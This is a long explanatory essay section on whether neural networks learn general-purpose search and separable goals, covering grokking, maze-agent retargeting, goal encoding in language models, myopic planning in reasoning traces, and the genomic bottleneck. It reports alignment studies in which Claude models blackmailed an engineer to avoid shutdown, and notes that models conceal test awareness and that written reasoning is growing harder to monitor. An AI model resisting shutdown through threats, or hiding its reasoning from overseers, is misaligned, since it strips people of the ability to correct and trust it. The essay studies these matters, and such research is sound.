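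Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse is compact, like Newton's law, and works for every orbit in the simulation. A network can therefore fail to learn Newton's law without relying on a collection of narrow rules. Training rewarded accurate prediction, and fitting an ellipse gave more accurate predictions than using Newton's law when the input was long. Liu and colleagues used a simplified version of the task, so they haven't shown that the original network fitted ellipses.

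### When a compact method replaces memorised answers

The small transformer that Furman cited, which learned to add numbers modulo 113, did replace stored answers with a general method. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out its algorithm from the weights. Its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped late in training, a pattern known as grokking.

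The network turns each number into an angle, so that $a$ becomes $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It uses five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It then adds the angles for $a$ and $b$, here called $\alpha$ and $\beta$, using the school identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and a matching one for the sine. Finally it scores every possible answer $c$ by

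$$\sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

With only one value of $k$, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. With all five weighted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the closest wrong answer about 2.6. Removing any of these five frequencies made the network's predictions worse, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved them.

The circuit behind the sudden jump in accuracy grew gradually. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes it built the general method, although its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. Then the memorised answers faded and the accuracy jumped.

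Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay, the penalty on large weights, leads networks to replace memorisation with a general method. Each new example adds to the penalty for memorising, but the general method already covers that example. Suppose the general circuit incurs a penalty of 1,000 and memorising incurs half a point per example. The penalties are equal at 2,000 examples, but at 3,000 the penalty for memorising is 1,500, so training shifts toward the general circuit.

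The theory also predicts that a network will go back to memorising if training continues on too few examples. In this illustration, memorising 1,000 examples would take only 500 units. Varma and colleagues tested this and observed the reversal. They also trained a network on a data set close to the critical size, and it generalised only partly, reaching 83% accuracy on unseen examples.

Later work suggests that the algorithm takes shape even earlier. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied networks trained on data with many wrong labels, which prevented them from generalising. Idealised models built from the angles in the networks' weights reached 95.8% accuracy, while the networks reached only 0.40%. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how frequencies compete within each neuron and how the starting weights determine which one wins.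 On modular addition, gradient descent could strengthen the method gradually, which it couldn't do on the path-star graphs.

### What separates these cases

The difference seems to come from what the compact method had to replace, not from the need for an exact answer, since ordinary subtraction has exact answers too. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, it had to replace memorised answers, which were useless for new pairs and needed larger weights with every added example. The rules in a language model already work for many new problems, so more data adds little to the weights they need. Varma and colleagues' argument therefore implies much weaker pressure to replace them during training. Wall-following had the same advantage over the general maze solver.

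Loose rules also help early in training. A model that guesses evenly among 1,000 possible answers has a loss of $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$. A rule that narrows them to the 31 numbers from 150 to 180 halves this to $\ln 31 \approx 3.4$, so gradient descent pushes the model strongly toward learning it.

The amount of data and the training settings also matter. Nanda and colleagues' networks didn't grok without weight decay or another form of regularization, which discourages complicated solutions. With enough data, they generalized without the long delay. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers can also cause or prevent grokking by changing the size of the starting weights. Nikankin and colleagues don't know whether regularization would lead language models to learn a better method of arithmetic.

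Longer training might also help, and a reader of the Othello report suggested testing whether that network would eventually replace its rules. The modular addition network was trained on its data 40,000 times over. But Pythia's rules became more settled as training went on, with no sign that they were being replaced. Another possible cause is that the addition method fits into a single transformer layer, while updating an Othello board move by move needs a loop. None of these studies varied all the possible causes separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

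### What a search for local rules can miss

A researcher who compares neurons one at a time with a list of simple patterns is likely to find simple patterns. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their categories reflect what people find easy to recognise. A researcher using this method might miss a search spread across many neurons, or see it only as a set of local rules.

This may already have happened with the Sokoban network, whose competing routes were not found until a second study. Each step in building a route follows a local rule, such as extending it by one square, and only the interaction between steps shows that the network is choosing among routes. In the arithmetic and Othello studies, the researchers switched neurons off as well as identifying them. This makes the findings stronger, but the tests can't rule out a larger organisation that uses the same neurons.

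Network size also complicates the results. Nikankin and colleagues found similar rules in models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, but all four models they studied date from 2021 to 2024, and later ones may do arithmetic differently. Othello-GPT's investigators suspected that it was much too large for its task, which left room for rules that a smaller network would have to compress.

### Moving the cheese

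The fifth premise of the argument for learned search is that the search takes its target as a separable input. A retargeting test checks this by changing only the activations that seem to hold the target. If the premise holds, the network should search for the new target about as well as it did for the old one, as A* does in a route planner when the user enters a different city.

Edits that don't replace a network's target can produce similar changes in behaviour. A driver who still wants to reach Seattle will take a different road if someone alters her map or her planned route. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) reports that editing a transformer's internal map of a maze changed its path, and Bush and colleagues edited a Sokoban agent's plan, but neither edit replaced the target.

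Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

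In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances. One was the straight-line distance from the fork in the path to the cheese, which mattered even when the walking distance was the same. An agent that only looked for the shortest path to the cheese would not use the straight-line distance.

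The activations about halfway through the network form 128 grids, with 32,768 values in all. Eleven of the grids have high values near the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in these eleven grids with the same grids' values from other mazes and checked the agent's most likely move at the fork. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The eleven grids therefore mainly carry the location of the cheese.

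Mini and colleagues then raised a single value in one grid, at the point matching a square they had chosen. The agent often went to that area and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in the maze in turn, and took the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of making each correct move toward it. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this score averaged 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all eleven.

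These figures are probabilities per move, not success rates. If each move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.695, the agent would follow the whole path only about 2.6% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour. The edits worked less well in larger mazes and on squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Placing real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

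In another edit, the researchers subtracted the cheese's effect on the activations, and the agent then mostly behaved as if there were no cheese. Adding this effect instead didn't make the agent seek the cheese more. Similarly, the researchers could strengthen the agent's tendency to go to the top right, but the reverse edit didn't weaken it.

### Two explanations for partial retargeting

The agent may have a weak goal slot, meaning that several grids store the location it is heading for and other parts of the network store more copies. An edit that misses some copies would then leave the agent with conflicting information, which would explain why editing eleven grids worked better than editing one.

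But the same results could come from two competing heuristics, perhaps one to approach cheese that looks close and another to head for the top right. A false cheese location would trigger the first while the second still steered the agent toward the corner. Editing more grids would strengthen the first heuristic, but squares far from the usual route would still be hard to reach.

Tests with real cheese provide a partial check, because moving the cheese should update every copy of its location in the network. The agent still failed to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes where it had to choose, so missed copies can't be the whole explanation. The result favours competing heuristics, or a slot whose contents depend on the maze. A stronger test would set a new kind of target, such as the square farthest from the cheese, and see whether the agent could use its maze-solving ability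 to get there.

### Later attempts to find or change a target

An agent can also recognise its target by resemblance. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studied an agent that heads for places whose internal representations are similar to that of its goal. When the researchers altered the representations of a patch in one room, the agent often made a detour into it, even on runs where it later reached the true goal. The edit affected which places the agent treated as good, which is closer to changing its criterion than to changing its map. However, the agent's designers had supplied the goal as an input, so training did not have to create the separation between criterion and map.

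Edits to larger networks have often had little effect. *STAGE* (2026) recorded activations from a robot-control model given one target, then inserted them into one layer while the model was working on a different target. The robot's action moved toward the action for the inserted target in 37 of 100 trials, and on average it ended up slightly farther away. Yet a probe could read the relevant information from that layer.

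*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar gap. Pushing a model's activations in a direction associated with a chosen action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more than a random push of the same size. Replacing the model's whole state over the last 12 words or word fragments of its reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases at best. Changing the written reasoning had a much stronger effect. These results show that information can be readable inside a network even when editing it there doesn't reliably change what the network does. A failed edit doesn't prove that a target is missing, because the network may hold copies elsewhere.

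There are signs that language models, too, are drawn to objects other than their goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model with about 20 billion weights navigated small grids written out as text. Probes recovered a rough map of the grid from its activations, including the location of the goal. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key.

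The most successful transfer of a target so far involves programming. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-weight model lists of two to four subtasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. Attention heads bring information from earlier text to the current position, and the researchers selected 122 whose outputs identified the next subtask. When they copied these outputs into the model while it processed a program in another language, it began the same operation in up to 96% of cases, counting partial versions as successes. It wrote different code to suit the new language, so the heads specified the operation and the rest of the network determined how to carry it out.

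The model stored the subtask in more than one place. When Sen Sharma and colleagues prevented the 122 heads from reading the instructions, the model still did most subtasks correctly. Its performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250 heads.

Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the instructions as it writes, compares them with the code so far, and works out what remains, rather than carrying its goal forward. When the researchers changed what the heads read from the instructions partway through a subtask, the model switched to a different subtask. This supports the fifth premise for subtasks written by a user, where the text serves as the goal slot. If the model had acquired a final target in training, there would be no such text to reread, and these edits would not change the target.

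## Search and targets in current language models

Current language models take on almost any task a user can describe. OpenAI's listed uses for its model GPT-6 Astra include filling in online forms, updating customer records, plotting scientific data, and building a website and testing its features. The model's weights stay the same from job to job, and only the input text changes. Such a model already does something close to general-purpose search by Wentworth's definition, which concerns only inputs and outputs. Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires a process that compares candidates, and a system built around a language model could have that process in any of three places.

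One puzzle is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each once. If a model immediately answers 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), any search happened inside the network's forward passes. It might instead use written-out search, listing a dozen failed combinations before finding one that works. Or a separate program might ask the model for 1,000 quick answers, evaluate each with a calculator, and keep one that equals 24, in which case the program does the searching and the model doesn't need to compare anything.

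When the target is in outside software, a programmer who wants 25 instead of 24 can edit one number in the checking program. But people designed that program, so its easily changed target is no evidence that training produces one. Software like this also depends heavily on the model's guesses, as Shah's argument about plans would suggest. If 1% of the model's answers are right, 500 tries include a right one 99.3% of the time, but if only one in a million is right, they include one in about 1 of every 2,000 runs.

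### Computation that stays unwritten

Researchers can now read some of what a large model computes between its input and its next word. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens. It estimates how small changes in a layer's activations would affect the model's later output, and uses this to turn the activations into a list of concepts. An earlier version averaged these effects over many positions in text, some of which were very noisy. The new one groups similar activations and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate results that a model uses in reasoning more reliably than the earlier version did.

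For example, a network asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands might produce "France" as an intermediate result. Finding "France" inside the network would show that it works in stages, but not that it compared France with other countries. To show search, researchers would need evidence of several candidates and a criterion for choosing among them, as with the competing routes in the Sokoban network.

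*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for translating activations into sentences. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. If the description leaves out important information, the rebuilt activation is less accurate. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but wrote nothing about it. The training doesn't force the descriptions to be faithful, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods. Written reasoning is therefore an incomplete record of what affects a model's behaviour.

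The unwritten part of language models' reasoning seems to be growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Getting better at solving problems without written reasoning could come from search, but also from better heuristics or more knowledge.

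The newsletter Latent Space calls GPT-6 Astra "lightly looped". The term "looped transformer" usually means one that runs some of its layers more than once before it produces each word. If the phrase has that meaning here, the model can reuse a routine within a forward pass, which weakens Vendrov's objection about separate layers.

### How reinforcement learning rewards search in text

Writing removes the limit on how many steps a model can do in sequence. A network with 100 layers can do about 100 sequential steps in a forward pass. If it writes 10,000 words, it runs 10,000 passes, each of which can use the words already written, so the longest possible chain has about a million steps. Every pass uses the same weights, so the model needs only one learned copy of the updating step. It could solve the maze by writing down the labels for all 200 squares, reading them back, and repeating this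 50 times.

Long chains fail easily, though. The maze takes 10,000 labels, and a model that gets each one right 99.9% of the time would get them all right only about once in 22,000 attempts. A model that detects and corrects its errors has a large advantage, and reinforcement learning can reward it for doing so.

In the simplest version of this training, a model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer, and a program checks only the final answers. Training then changes the weights $\phi$ after each solution in proportion to

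$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(\text{text} \mid \text{problem})$$

where $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $b$ is the average reward on that problem, and $\pi_\phi$ is the probability that the model writes that text. The formula makes texts with right answers more likely and texts with wrong answers less likely.

Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of single attempts and can reliably recognise a wrong answer. If it retries after each failure, up to a total of four attempts, it succeeds 59% of the time. If half of its solutions stop after one attempt and the other half allow four, the average reward is about 0.4. The solutions that allow retries score well above that average, so training makes retrying more common, even though the training program does not check for retries. The benefit depends on how well the model checks its answers. If it accepts half of the wrong ones,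 allowing four attempts raises its success rate to only 32%.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if the model sometimes shows it already. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) gave two small language models, Qwen and Llama, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a given total. Qwen improved far more. It already tended to check its results and backtrack from failed attempts, while Llama rarely did either. After the researchers trained Llama on examples of these behaviours, along with setting subgoals and working backward from the total, reinforcement learning improved it about as much as Qwen. Examples with the right behaviours but wrong answers worked about as well as examples with correct answers.

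These results give some support to the fourth premise of the argument for learned search, that gradient descent can reach a search algorithm and the network can run it. Half of a search algorithm may be useless inside a network, which could stop gradient descent from building one gradually. But human writing contains examples of people trying something, finding a mistake and starting again. A model can learn a rough search by imitating them, and reinforcement learning can then improve it. Wentworth was referring to this route in 2024 when he noted that language models can reuse a procedure by imitating a person who thinks aloud. The route has limits, since Saparov and colleagues found that their small networks still had difficulty searching large graphs even when they wrote out intermediate steps.

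The same results are weaker evidence about the third premise, that training prefers simple solutions. Retrying became more common because it earned more reward, whether or not it has a short description in the weights. The model could also imitate failed attempts that people had written down, so its search comes partly from the training text.

### Search trees from a board game

A language model can write pages of analysis without using them to choose its answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested whether this happens in four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to line up four wins. The game is less common online than chess, so language models are less likely to play it from memory. Psychologists also already had a tested model of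 how people plan in it.

Chen and colleagues had each pair of 27 language models play four games, for a total of 1,404. Full reasoning was available for 14 of the models, which gave 9,696 pieces of reasoning to analyse. GPT-5 turned each piece into a tree, with the current position as the root, the moves that the playing model considered as branches, and the replies it considered as further branches. A sample of these trees closely matched trees that people had made by hand.

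Models that wrote larger trees won more often. The clearest case was GPT-OSS-120B, which played at two reasoning-effort settings. With the same weights, the higher setting produced larger trees and more wins, so the extra reasoning must have caused the improvement.

Models benefited more from breadth, the number of first moves they considered, than from depth, the number of moves they looked ahead. Among models that considered the same number of first moves, those that looked further ahead did not win detectably more. Average maximum depth ranged from 1 to 3.48 moves across models, counting both players' moves, compared with four to six for people in the earlier research.

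To find out how the trees affected the choice of move, the researchers gave each position $s$ a score $h(s)$ based on features such as three pieces in a row. They then combined the scores in different ways and checked which combination best predicted the move that the model played. When it is the opponent's turn, one of these rules is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min_{s'} V(s')$$

where $s'$ stands for the positions that the opponent's replies lead to. At the end of a branch, $V(s)$ is just $h(s)$. If $\gamma$ is 1, only the positions at the ends of the branches count, as in a standard chess program. If $\gamma$ is 0, the player looks only at the position right after its own move, which Chen and colleagues call myopic.

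For example, suppose an attacking move leads to a position worth 5, but the best reply reduces it to −10. A quiet move leads to a position worth 3, and the best reply reduces it to 2. A player with $\gamma = 1$ chooses the quiet move. A player with $\gamma = 0.1$ values the attack at 3.5 and the quiet move at 2.9, so it attacks, even if it has written down the reply that refutes the attack.

For every language model, the best value of $\gamma$ was close to zero. When the myopic rule and the full-tree rule predicted different moves and one of them was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. In people, the full-tree rule had predicted moves better than the myopic rule.

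The researchers also deleted parts of the reasoning in three models and had each model choose again from what was left.

| Text deleted | Moves changed, model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| The same, but keeping analysis of the move's immediate effects | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping analysis of later moves | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
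| Conclusion and all analysis of the most-discussed rejected move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The analysis of the chosen move clearly mattered, but nearly all of its effect came from the part about immediate consequences. The test may understate the value of looking further ahead, because a model that has worked through a long line can then write "this move is strong" in a sentence about the move itself, and that sentence remains when the long line is deleted. The prediction results don't have this weakness, but they depend on $h$ being a fair approximation of how the models evaluate positions.

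The models are still searching, by the definition used in the argument for learned search, because they consider several moves, judge the resulting positions and choose a good one. "Myopic" refers to how far ahead they look when judging a position. They still take the opponent into account, because $h$ counts the opponent's unfinished lines, and the models that gave these threats more weight won more often. The study is evidence against the assumption that a model that writes a long, branching piece of reasoning chose its move through an equally elaborate search.

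Even after the researchers deleted all text about the chosen move, the models chose it again in about 40% to 68% of cases. The remaining text, including a general survey of the board, was often enough. A single forward pass may also have been enough, since a network that immediately rates the move highly doesn't need the analysis. For the models that considered few moves, the set of moves considered was already a good predictor of the move played. This again supports Shah's view that much depends on the proposals.

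The comparison with people is indirect because the models' trees come from what they wrote, while psychologists inferred people's trees from the moves they played. A model may look further ahead than it writes down. The study also covers only one game, and Lindsey's account suggests that the models it tested depend more on written reasoning than the newest ones do.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the short-sightedness may arise because transformers have trouble carrying a value from the end of a branch back to its beginning when the two are far apart in the text. They also suggest that ignoring distant positions may be sensible. If a model imagines each new position correctly 80% of the time, it gets a line of five moves right only about 33% of the time. Useless analysis may persist, they suggest, because models, unlike people, lose little by thinking longer.

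### An open problem and everyday research work

Board games have exact rules and quick results, so they may give a poor idea of what models do with hard problems over several days. In November 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008. The conjecture concerns how many bits of a random input a computer must read to answer a yes-or-no question. Aaronson (2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*) explains that the proof rules out a class of quantum speed-ups that most experts already doubted. Swayne (2026, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*) notes that the result limits the number of reads, not the total computing time.

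The mathematical core is a claim about polynomials whose value always lies between 0 and 1 when the variables are bits. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. One small example is

$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

Flipping $x_4$ always changes $f$ by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of $x_3$ is 0.01, and those of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0.02 each. The theorem guarantees that if such a polynomial has a low degree and varies a lot, some bit has a substantial influence, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can then read the most influential bits and predict a quantum computer's output.

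According to *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof with its own research system, which ran instances of an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems. The proof combines ideas from several earlier papers "in a rather magical way", according to four Stanford researchers who had settled a special case.

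Mathematicians had looked for this proof for years, and Aaronson had blogged in 2019 about an attempt that turned out to contain an error, so the system could not have succeeded by recalling a stored answer. Many instances could each have made a few guesses, with Lean rejecting the bad ones. One instance could have tried and abandoned many approaches in a long text. Or the network could have recognised which older ideas would fit together without comparing many alternatives, as an experienced mathematician sometimes does. The finished proof would be the same in each case, and Lean checks only whether the proof is valid, not how it was found.

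The system as a whole was retargetable, since it moved on to other problems. A statement in Lean is an unusually clear target, because changing the statement changes which proofs the program accepts. But people built that part of the system, as they did for the puzzle of making 24. The success is strong evidence that a model and a reliable checker can together search well on very hard problems, but much weaker evidence that the model itself contains a goal slot.

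Models do less well when they have to judge their own work. The research group Epoch AI tests them on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In the October 2026 round, the leading models met about 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. In research tasks, the models relied on first attempts and reused existing ideas. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

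That preference could explain the reliance on first attempts. Writing several drafts helps only if someone can tell which is best. If the model's judgement is unrelated to quality, the draft it picks is no better than its first, so it loses little by stopping after one draft and saves the time it would have spent searching.

Another explanation is less favourable to general-purpose search. Reinforcement learning may have taught models to try, check and backtrack on mathematics and code, where a program can mark the answers, but this skill may not have carried over to research plans. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by giving a model a reliable outside judge for its research plans. If the model then wrote and compared many drafts without further training, its ability to search would already be general, and it would have lacked only a way to judge its plans.

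### Prompts as targets

Even if the prompt serves as a goal slot, as in Sen Sharma and colleagues' programming tests, training may also have given the model a final target, of which the user's task is one subproblem. In the terms of Shah's exchange with Wentworth, the prompt would supply the goal for one call to a search routine, but the outermost call would be something else.

A model's behaviour depends on more than its prompt. A model asked to book the cheapest flight may refuse to use a stolen credit card number it finds in an email. Either a lasting target, such as "serve people well", or a learned rule against fraud would explain the refusal. Such a rule would be like a route planner's setting to avoid toll roads, which constrains the route to any destination without giving the planner a second destination or a hidden purpose.

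One way to look for a common target is to train a model in one kind of situation and test it in a very different one. The training should change behaviour in both situations if a single target governs them, but only in the first if separate rules do. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results of this type in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop older Claude models from acting harmfully in fictional tests. In one test, the model is given a goal in its prompt, then learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

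Averaged over three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 acted harmfully in 22% of cases. Kutasov and colleagues then trained it on different sets of examples. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Refusals in situations much like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
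| More of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples are ordinary conversations in which the user has to decide what to do, whereas in the tests the model itself has the dilemma and can act on it by sending emails. Training on this small set still worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that closely resembled the tests. It also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, where training on the near-copies had helped little.

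The reasons in the examples mattered more than the actions. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite its advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19% instead of about 1%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. In related runs, the improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

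Lindsey's overall assessment, seven months later, is less encouraging. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many versions in search of methods that carry over, and whose results included one that didn't.

### Two readings of uneven generalisation

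Someone who expects a common target can cite the advice experiment. Its conversations and tests share almost nothing on the surface, so the training must have changed something that both use. The failures would then happen because training can teach a local rule without changing the common target. For example, a model could learn to refuse blackmail whenever an affair and a shutdown appear in the same story, and still behave as before in a different story.

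A sceptic like Belrose would argue that if behaviour came from one target, it should be hard to change in only one context, yet Lindsey reports that behaviour often does change this way. Changes that carry over to other contexts don't require a target either. Weighing the interests of everyone affected is useful both for giving advice and for deciding what to do, so a network could learn it as a heuristic and use it for both.

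The test is therefore weaker than it first appears, because each reading can explain both outcomes. In the fictional tests, the prompt still supplied the goal, such as serving American interests. One model trained on the advice examples wrote out five options, including blackmail, judged each, and chose to comply with the shutdown. Its training had changed the means it would accept in pursuing the goal, much like telling a route planner to avoid toll roads. If the text reflects how the model chose, the training changed the criterion of a written-out search. It did not replace one final goal with another, though the fifth premise, that a search takes its target as a separable input, suggests such a replacement is possible.

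Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both identical training in good behaviour. The models generalised from this shared training to different values. As in the mazes with red doors, the training was compatible with more than one interpretation, and the earlier documents influenced which one each model learned.

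These results suggest that the common part is something like a character, which situations bring out to different degrees. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the tests when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Changing the name should not have this effect if a target is built into every decision. They also asked models about their values using two wordings, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The answers differed even after training on the constitution, and a gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

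## Humans as an example of selected problem-solving ability

People behave differently from one situation to the next, but they can plan for almost any goal, from a dinner party to a Moon landing. Nobody designed this ability; it evolved through natural selection, which favoured whatever traits led to more descendants. Supporters of the argument for learned search therefore cite humans as a case where selection produced general-purpose search. Critics answer that people search less than they seem to, and that evolution differs from gradient descent in ways that weaken the comparison.

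Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as the training optimizer and the human brain as a mesa-optimizer. On their account, most organisms, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Human behaviour comes partly from such heuristics and partly from optimization in the brain, which is why people can do things that none of their ancestors did. People can also pursue goals that natural selection doesn't favour, as when a couple plan their lives very well but decide not to have children. In a footnote, they call the comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

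Evolution selects only for results, and it produced humans, who can plan, so a process of this kind can produce a planner. Whether gradient descent is likely to produce one depends on how closely it resembles evolution.

### A genome too small for the brain

Whitelam (2026) shows in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* that a simple algorithm of mutation and selection follows the gradient on average, with some noise, as long as the mutations are small. So although mutation and selection look much cruder than gradient descent, which calculates the direction of improvement, this may not be the important difference between them.

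A more important difference is what each process can change. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights directly. Evolution can change the brain's wiring only by changing genes, and Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculated how little wiring they could list. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or six billion bits. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and it takes about 37 bits to specify which neuron a connection leads to. A full list would therefore need

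$$10^{11} \times 10^{3} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

Specifying every connection in a human brain would take roughly 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. Zador calls this restriction the genomic bottleneck. A worm with 302 neurons could have its whole wiring diagram in its genes, but a mammal's genes have to contain general rules for growing a brain. A very simple rule would be "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours".

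In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Vendrov argues that humans are a poor guide to neural networks. A genome can hold only limited information, so evolution had to favour solutions with a short description length, and search may be one of them. Current training has no such restriction, since networks usually have more weights than they need. Humans could therefore be mesa-optimizers because of a pressure that gradient descent lacks.

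Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested what such a restriction does to artificial networks. They used a small network as the "genome", which took the labels of any two neurons in a larger network and output the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network on a task for a while, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one's output, and repeated the cycle. They then measured how well the rebuilt network performed before any further training.

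| Task | Compression | Accuracy when rebuilt | Accuracy with full ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10% on each task. On the video game BeamRider, the rebuilt network played almost as well as a fully trained one, even after about 3,500-fold compression.

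Compression sometimes helped with new tasks too. When Shuvaev and colleagues used the photograph network as a starting point for reading house numbers, the compressed version worked as well as the full one, with 92 times fewer parameters to pass on. The compressed digit network, however, didn't help in learning to recognise clothes. They also trained a simulated cheetah to run. It often learned odd tricks without compression, such as gliding on its back, but with compression it ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

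These results support the idea that a bottleneck favours reusable solutions over narrow tricks. They don't show that it favours search, because the researchers didn't look for search in any of the networks, and general visual features would explain the success with house numbers. Both networks learned by gradient descent, so the narrow channel that Vendrov imagined for future training methods is feasible.

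### Whether the bottleneck explains human planning

A commenter under Vendrov's post thought he had overestimated the bottleneck. The commenter doubted that humans could have been so successful without search, and asked what other kind of algorithm could match them. People can build steam engines, for example, without first breeding generations of better steam-engine builders. On this view, search evolved because it was useful, and it would be just as useful to a network with no bottleneck.

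Other animals also give us reason to doubt that the bottleneck is a full explanation. Zador notes that the human genome is about average in size for a mammal, and other mammals' brains are also far too complex for their genes to specify in full, yet no other mammal builds engines. Much of what animals do is innate, so a small genome evidently has room for elaborate heuristics. For example, spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' burrows.

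Zador's account of when animals learn resembles the first premise of the argument for learned search, which is that the tasks are too varied for stored responses. If two species are equally capable as adults, one that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth outcompetes one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, because more of its young survive. Learning is an advantage when the right behaviour depends on facts that change too fast for evolution to follow. A fruit-eating animal can be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the groves are. Variety therefore favours learning, but an animal that remembers where the fruit is doesn't need to compare plans.

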